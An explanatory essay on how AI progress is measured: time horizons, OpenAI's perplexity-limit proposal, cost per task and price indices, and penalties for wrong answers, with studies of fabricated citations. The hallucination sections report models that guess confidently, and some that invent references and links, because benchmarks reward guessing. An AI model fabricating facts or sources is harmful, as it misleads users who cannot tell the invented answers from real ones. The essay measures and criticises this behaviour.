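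A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on METR's tasks, the gap would only mean a delay of that length. Naam argues that performance on real work is improving more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much less between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. But five months is a short period, and employees may give harder work to better models, which could lower the success rate at a given task length and hide some of the improvement.

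Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses one of Naam's charts to argue that graphs of exponential progress can mislead. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reported worse results on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that people disagree about what the difference means. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

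### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Text prediction offers a way to avoid choosing tasks altogether. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers check its progress on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. Log-perplexity is the model's average error on that text:

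log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its errors (−ln pᵢ) are 0.69 and 1.39, and its log-perplexity is their average, 1.04. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

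On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He wrote that it had long been OpenAI's main way of tracking progress in pretraining, and published some of the company's internal results. The middle column of the table shows these results converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, assuming the results use natural logarithms.

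| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning steps |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further major abilities, of unknown kinds |

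An increase from 37% to 47% seems small for the difference between holding a conversation and solving open problems in mathematics. The measure ranks models, but people had to observe the models to learn which abilities each value corresponded to. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that nobody could have been sure beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

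Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in models in the 0.68–0.70 range. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to test the arguments for their safety, before anyone first uses one. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He does not propose the 0.68–0.70 range as the limit and, as PYMNTS notes, he did not set a first limit or a date.

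### The weights inside log-perplexity

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure of progress. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could achieve.

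The choice of text raises the problem of weights again. If the held-out text contains several kinds of writing, log-perplexity is the average of the scores on each kind, weighted by share of tokens. In a collection that is 80% code and 20% prose, an improvement of 0.01 on code offsets a worsening of 0.04 on prose. Every token also counts equally, so a digit that makes a date wrong has the same weight as a routine bracket.

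The values OpenAI published come from its internal codebase. Pachocki says he wanted to share the numbers OpenAI relies on most, and admits that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Other developers can't test their models on this code unless OpenAI shares it, and a model that predicts it well might be worse at predicting medical notes or Arabic.

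Two models may divide the same text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%. Both give the whole word a 25% chance, but their log-perplexities are 1.39 and 0.69. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that divides the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, an uncorrected graph would understate the progress.

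The significance of an improvement in text prediction depends on the lowest possible score, which is unknown. Some text is impossible to predict with certainty because the writer could have continued in several ways. If the minimum is 0.6, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the removable error. If the minimum is 0.3, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equal steps on this scale need not represent equal progress either.

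### Progress that text prediction does not record

Improvements made after pretraining are the most serious omission. Models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, which Pachocki acknowledges greatly increases their capabilities without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

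Over the same interval, the ECI rose from 125.8 to 153.8. This 28-point rise is 1.4 times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale. By the rule of thumb Naam uses, it corresponds to an 80% horizon nearly fifty times as long. Someone who followed only perplexity would have missed this large improvement and thought that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress during these years. The ECI alone, however, doesn't show which stage of training the improvement came from.

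Pretraining has since sped up. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and that a model OpenAI has so far used only internally is even further ahead. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

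### Reactions to the proposal

PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low text-prediction score does not prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different developers' scores are not directly comparable. The first objection is clearly right, since a model can become better at predicting text that contains false statements. It matters less if the score is used to warn that new abilities may be coming, because the score can serve that purpose even if the model isn't truthful.

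Supporters mostly welcomed the publication of the data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as a natural measure to track and set limits around. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast AI 2027, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier redacted the most important evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

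Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its perplexity scores. He thinks the scores are useful even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because changes within one family of models matter most initially. He also says that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a concrete alternative measure. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for controlling the pace of development. He still thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

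That is a good argument for limiting perplexity rather than computing power, because a developer could stay within a computing limit while building ever better models with the same hardware. But models can also improve under a perplexity limit. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's 0.91, they could still have made most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

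## Counting operating cost

A model's score can rise because the model has improved or because someone spent more on running it. None of the measures described so far separates the two. For instance, two models that succeed on the same tasks have the same time horizon, even if one costs ten times as much per attempt. Ord criticizes METR's charts for this. He writes that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, while the charts show only task length.

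### Three questions about price

People read a rising line of record scores as the answer to three different questions. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker wants to know the best result a model can achieve at any price. A small company wants to know the best result it can get within its budget. A firm automating a job with fixed requirements needs to know the price of meeting them, and may not care what the best models can do beyond that.

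The answers can be far apart. These are some of the results that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3 of its index:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 |

The best score in the table at any price is 53, and a chart of record scores would show only that result. With an average budget of $1 per task, the best score is 42. GLM-5.3-Flash achieves this for 25 cents per task, while Terra costs more for the same score.

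The *cost–performance frontier* covers all three questions. It consists of the models that no other model dominates on score and cost. Terra is not on it, because GLM-5.3-Flash has the same score for 18% of the cost. Astra seems to dominate Fable 5.1 in the same way, but Artificial Analysis puts both on the frontier, presumably because Fable's score is slightly higher before rounding. If so, a buyer who wants the highest score at any price would choose Fable and pay an extra $4.37 per task for less than one point. A buyer whose work resembles the business projects in AA-Briefcase has a better reason to pay extra, since Fable beat Astra on that test.

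One model can occupy several points on the frontier. Astra has five effort settings, and each was the cheapest way to reach its score. A new release can also move only one end of the frontier, so people who spend 20 cents a task and people who spend $5 may see progress at different times.

### From tokens to completed tasks

Developers usually charge by the token, but the cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

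cost per attempt = price per token × tokens per attempt

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, combines the two lines to calculate dollars per correct answer.

The three prices can move in different directions. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $5 per million tokens, but its new model uses 300,000 tokens per attempt, up from 100,000 for the old one. The price per token has halved, but the cost per attempt has risen from $1 to $1.50. If the success rate has also doubled, from 40% to 80%, the cost per success has fallen from $2.50 to about $1.88.

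On FrontierMath, the cost of reaching a given score fell even though the price per token rose. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost of that score fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. A measure based only on token prices would have shown AI getting more expensive.

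Token counts are an unreliable measure of cost because developers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. Text the model reads costs less than text it writes, and text it has recently processed (*cached input*) costs even less. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the bill, while cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill.

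*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the ratio of input to output prices can decide which of two tasks is more expensive. For example, suppose one task uses 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and another uses 10,000 of each. The first task costs more if an output token is less than ten times the price of an input token, and the second costs more if it is over ten times the price. A developer could therefore change which task is more expensive just by changing its prices.

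The number of tokens matters most for agents, which reread the same material at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as single-round reasoning tasks and 1,200 times as many as coding chats. Usage also varied widely between problems and between runs, so a buyer can't work out the cost of a job from the price list alone.

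### The invented example in dollars

In the invented example, the old model completes 60% of coding tasks at $1 per attempt and the new one completes 80% at $3. Each completed task therefore costs $1.67 ($1/0.6) with the old model and $3.75 ($3/0.8) with the new one, more than twice as much.

This calculation assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt itself. If the user has to spend L dollars repairing each failure, the average cost per task is

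old model: 1 + 0.4L

new model: 3 + 0.2L

The two models cost the same when L is $10, and the new one is cheaper only when L is higher. At L = $50, for instance, a task costs $21 with the old model and $13 with the new one. Ten minutes of work by a programmer who earns $60 an hour costs $10, so the new model would probably be cheaper overall for most professional work.

The $10 is also the cost of each extra success. Over 100 tasks, the new model costs $200 more and completes 20 more. The $3.75 average doesn't show this because it spreads the extra cost over all 80 successes, including 60 that the old model could have delivered for less.

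A user who can detect failures automatically, like the programmer who tests all her code, can do better by running the old model first and giving the new model only the 40% of tasks the old one fails. If the new model can do everything the old one can, she still completes 80% of the tasks, at an average of $1 + 0.4 × $3 = $2.20. Including repairs, this costs less than using the old model alone when a repair costs more than $6.

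She could also run the old model twice. If second attempts succeeded as often as first ones, she would complete 84% of the tasks for $1.40 each, better than the new model on both success rate and cost. But second attempts probably succeed less often, because failures cluster on hard tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answers worries like Ord's by comparing the cost of running models with human wages. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. On this view, operating costs are growing because models take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

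If one attempt costs 3% as much as paying a person, and a person redoes the half of tasks that fail, the average cost is 3% + 50% = 53% of the human cost, nearly all of it from redoing failed tasks. Doubling the spending on computing would then save money if it raised the success rate from 50% to more than 53%. This estimate leaves out the cost of checking which attempts failed, but it suggests that for long tasks, reliability matters more to buyers than token prices.

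### Success and spending at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how well its coding agents did on its researchers' tasks and how much the researchers spent on the agents. Between March and October, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day.

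Researchers' daily spending rose fast. OpenAI (2026) reported in September that the median was more than $600 by mid-August. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the median was $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile, spending rose from $11,000 a day in September to $23,000 in October. These amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices for customers, so they probably don't match what the agents cost OpenAI to run.

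Daily spending depends on how many tasks researchers delegate as well as on what each task costs. Researchers were delegating far more, so the fourfold rise in daily spending over two months does not show that each task became four times as expensive. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, states that agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

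The rise in success is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The doubling understates the models' improvement if employees handed over harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents are good at.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of attempts to launch training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. If attempts of each kind cost the same, a success in the weakest category would cost about three times as much as one in the strongest. The value a researcher gets from the same model at the same prices could therefore vary widely from task to task.

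OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of what the agents are worth, but they suggest the researchers don't regard the spending as waste.

### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

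Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the lowest prices they could find in archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified. They then fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × time

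where β₂ is the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is the least certain, because it comes from only 19 models.

Even on one benchmark, how fast the price fell depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest score range and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Someone who uses the average rate to predict when a particular ability will become affordable could therefore be badly wrong.

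Better technology explains only part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After the researchers removed the effect of cheaper hardware, these prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose three- to eighteenfold a year. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that both trends are real. Models do better on many tasks with longer reasoning, so setting new records costs more, while matching last year's results keeps getting cheaper.

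To find out how much progress came with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues compared the growth in scores with and without a control for price. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the price stayed constant. The difference was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved models at mathematics and coding without directly raising their running costs. These are correlations, and expensive models may also have better training, so extra spending didn't necessarily cause half of the progress on GPQA Diamond.

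*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds on these estimates. It uses a weighted average of four measures to get one figure for yearly progress in efficiency. The open-weight result for GPQA Diamond, a 3.22-fold improvement with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, gets half of the weight, and the other three measures get a sixth each.

### A price index for AI

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates a price index for the whole market, as a statistical agency would. It combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers with an ability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The index covers text and code, and uses list prices without discounts.

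The difficulty is that quality improves mainly through new models. Suppose a developer sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then adds a much better one, also for $10. A *matched-model* index, which follows each model's own price, records no change, though buyers now get more for their money. A *hedonic* index estimates how price varies with quality and then measures how the price of the same quality changes. Zhu's version is

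log pₜ = α + βθ + δₜ

where pₜ is a model's price in month t and θ is its ability, estimated in much the same way as the ECI. The coefficient β is the extra price that goes with extra ability, and changes in δₜ are price changes at constant ability. Zhu refits the equation over successive 13-month windows, because β changes over time.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the hedonic index fell entirely because newer models offered more ability at similar prices. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

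The size of the fall depends on how the analysis handles uncertainty in the ability estimates and which benchmarks it uses as *anchors*, the ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Zhu found that six of the anchors behaved differently for models released in different years. This may be because some models were trained on the questions, though models from different years also differ in other ways. The table shows the annual fall in the logarithm of the price with and without these six anchors.

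| Treatment of uncertainty in ability | All ten anchors | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Treat the best estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Zhu chose the method in the first row before seeing the results, but doesn't know which of the three methods is correct. Removing the anchors lowers the rate by 0.40 in the second row and 0.51 in the third, but by only 0.17 in the first, and the interval for that drop includes zero.

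When Zhu removed the anchors, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models did. The price difference associated with a given gain in ability roughly halved. The hedonic index multiplies gains in ability by that price difference, so it fell much more slowly. The objection that a scale can rank models correctly and still misstate the gaps between them was theoretical for the ECI, but here the choice of anchors can more than halve the measured fall in prices.

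Zhu's first version also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied them to all the earlier months. Three versions of the per-task index differ on whether prices rose or fell, and all of their intervals include zero.

Other estimates of the fall in price are much larger. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about thirteenfold a year. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* gives fortyfold a year as a reasonable estimate.

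| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | The model | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | Ability, priced per token | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, priced per run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Performance, priced per task | About 13-fold |
| OpenAI | "A given level of intelligence" | About 40-fold |

Zhu's averaging over the whole market, instead of following the cheapest good models, could explain part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and that of Gundlach and colleagues, although Zhu also found that the price per token of the cheapest models above a set level of ability fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. The dates probably matter too, as prices may have fallen faster early on. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equivalent performance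 fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than threefold a year. Price per token also leaves out the saving when a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same result, which accounted for the entire saving on FrontierMath.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

A common reply is that a measure of capability should ignore cost, because whatever is expensive today will soon be cheap. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Someone preparing for a dangerous ability should want to know about it while it still costs $50,000 to use, especially since some attackers could afford that.

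Including price in the score would also let a developer raise its model's measured capability by halving its prices, without changing the model. Prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as technology, and many large customers pay less than the list price.

Even with falling prices, a chart of records is a poor guide to what people with fixed budgets can do. Suppose a record result costs $100 this year and the cost of a new record rises tenfold each year, while the price of any given result falls tenfold a year. Someone with $100 can afford this year's record now. Next year's record will cost $1,000 at first, so she can afford it two years from now. The following year's record will start at $10,000 and take two years to fall to $100, so she can afford it four years from now. She progresses at half the speed of the chart and falls further behind every year.

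More generally, if record costs grow by a factor of g a year and the price of a fixed result falls by a factor of f, progress on a fixed budget runs at this fraction of the speed of the records:

ln f / (ln f + ln g)

Gundlach and colleagues report ranges of 5 to 10 for f and 3 to 18 for g, which put the fraction between 36% and 68%. This calculation assumes that both trends are steady and that every result gets cheaper at the same rate, which their data contradict. Zhu's flat index for early 2026 is another reason not to rely on a particular rate.

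There is a good case for keeping price out of a capability score, but evaluators should still publish it. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI. They want evaluators to publish such costs because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more spending.

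## Counting fabricated answers and sources

A fabricated date or reference usually looks just like a correct one, so the user who asked for it may not notice the error, whereas a programmer who tests her code soon finds out when a model has failed. The user would often be better off if the model had declined to answer, but most benchmarks score both wrong answers and declined questions as zero.

### Why counting correct answers rewards guessing

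Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam where students bluff because a blank earns nothing. They describe two models that know the same things, and the one that always guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that declines.

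Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests teaches them to guess, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers:

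score = correct − k × wrong

Here k is another exchange rate, the number of correct answers that make up for one wrong answer. The table shows two invented models that are each asked 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Declined | 40 | 5 |
| Score at k = 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Score at k = 0.4 | 46 | 46 |
| Score at k = 1 | 40 | 25 |

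The bold model leads if wrong answers carry no penalty and trails if each one cancels a correct answer. It has 10 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones, so it leads only when the penalty k is below 10/25, or 0.4.

It is hard to say how many correct answers a wrong one should cancel, but there is an easier way to ask the question. A model that is right with probability p gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If we call this threshold t, then

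k = t/(1 − t)

Choosing k therefore sets how confident a model should be before it answers. A penalty of 1 corresponds to 50% confidence, 3 to 75% and 9 to 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The tie at k = 0.4 corresponds to about 29%, which is also the share of the bold model's 35 extra answers that were right. A novelist looking for ideas might accept a 29% threshold, but a doctor checking a dose would want one far above 90%.

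Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They propose instead stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A model could then adjust how readily it answers, and one model might be the best at every threshold. If the instructions don't state a threshold, a model has to use a single level of caution, which will suit some users better than others.

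The right threshold also depends on the kind of task. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might not work can still be useful when coding a new feature.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Intelligence Index, includes a penalty of this kind. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models couldn't search the web or use other tools, and were told to answer only if confident. Another model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per ton. An answer of "25" counted as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

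If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

combined score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The combined score runs from −100 to 100. It uses k = 1, so answering pays only above 50% confidence.

The table shows some of the launch results. The fourth column follows from the definitions, as do the combined scores marked "about".

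| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |

GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, yet it answered about half of the questions wrongly. This is possible because accuracy depends on how many questions a model gets right, while the hallucination rate depends only on what it does with the rest. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because there were so many questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

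The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. The bold model in the invented example has a hallucination rate of 87.5%, because it answered 35 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. But only 37% of its 95 answers were wrong.

The Intelligence Index weights accuracy and non-hallucination separately, now at 10% and 5%, instead of using the combined score. As a result, a model's total can fall when it learns more. Suppose the bold model learns the answers to the five questions it declined, giving it 65 right and 35 wrong. Its combined score rises from 25 to 30. But it no longer declines anything, so its hallucination rate rises from 87.5% to 100%. It gains 0.5 index points for accuracy and loses 0.625 for hallucination, so its total falls even though it has made no new mistakes. At 60% accuracy, learning the answers to declined questions lowers the total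 of any model with a hallucination rate above about 80%.

### The case of Grok 4.5

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 fourth on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. It scored 54, up 16 points from Grok 4.3. On AA-Omniscience, accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 25% to 54%. The table converts these rates into answers per 100 questions.

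| | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong | 16 | 26 |
| Declined or partially correct | 49 | 22 |
| Combined score | 18 | 26 |

Version 4.1 weights non-hallucination at 4% and accuracy at 8%, so the 29-point rise in Grok 4.5's hallucination rate lowered its total by about 1.2 points and the 17-point improvement in accuracy raised it by about 1.4. The test therefore contributed only 0.2 points to Grok's 16-point rise. The total doesn't show that the model had become much less likely to decline when it couldn't answer correctly.

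Whether Grok 4.5 did better on this test than Grok 4.3 depends on k, the penalty for a wrong answer. Grok 4.5 gave 17 more correct answers and about 10 more wrong ones, so it scores higher unless k is above about 1.8, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 64%. For someone who wants 75% confidence (k = 3), Grok 4.3 scores about −14 and Grok 4.5 about −26, both worse than if the model had declined every question. This calculation may be unfair to both models, because they might have declined more often if the instructions had stated such a high penalty.

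For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, the rise from 25% to 54% also looks worse than it was. Excluding partially correct answers, about 32% of the answers Grok 4.3 gave were wrong, compared with 33% for Grok 4.5. The main change was that Grok 4.5 answered far more questions with about the same reliability.

Artificial Analysis says that larger models commonly know more but are also more confident in what they know. Grok 4.5 is three times as large as its predecessor, Grok 4.3, which showed a similar but smaller tradeoff. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 was 8 points more accurate than Grok 4.20 but had a non-hallucination rate 8 points lower.

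### How often models invent sources

Models may fabricate more when asked for references than when asked factual questions, because a plausible list is easy to write. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser then looked up their 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases and counted those without a close match as fabricated. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. The table compares older and newer models from two developers.

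| Model | Citations | Fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 3,542 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 406 | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,781 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 3,885 | 56.8% |

These rates are probably somewhat too high. When Naser used a model with web search to recheck 75 of the citations counted as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real.

OpenAI's small model improved greatly from one generation to the next, while Anthropic's got worse. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer real references than GPT-4o-mini (3,149 against 4,282), so it scores higher only if k is above 0.36. Few people who need references would choose a lower penalty.

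Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate of Naser's ten models but one of the lowest hallucination rates in AA-Omniscience's launch results. The non-hallucination component of the Intelligence Index may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model will invent sources. One possible reason for the difference is that models taking AA-Omniscience are told it is better to decline than to be wrong, while Naser simply asked for references.

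Web search doesn't eliminate the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. It counted a link as fabricated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were fabricated. Since the archive is incomplete, some of these pages may once have existed.

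Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question and fabricated 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report. OpenAI's gave about 41 and fabricated 3.5%, or between one and two per report. Despite its fabricated links, Google's agent had one of the top scores for report quality on the benchmark that supplied the questions.

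Naser counted scholarly references, while Rao and colleagues counted web links. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of turning search on.

A source can also be real but cited incorrectly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory. If any error counts as a fabrication, the rate is about 49%. But a reader can usually find a paper despite a wrong page number, so an evaluator who wants to measure harm also has to decide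 how serious each kind of error is.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Authors may catch fabricated references before they publish, so the rates above don't show how many reach readers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by searching scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and the paper uses the rise above the earlier level as an estimate of fabricated references. The method can't identify which references are fabricated.

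By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN were fabricated. Researchers use these three sites to post papers before or without peer review. The estimate was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed journal articles. Assuming the trends continued until December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few fabricated references among many real ones, so readers can't avoid the problem by ignoring a handful of obviously bad papers.

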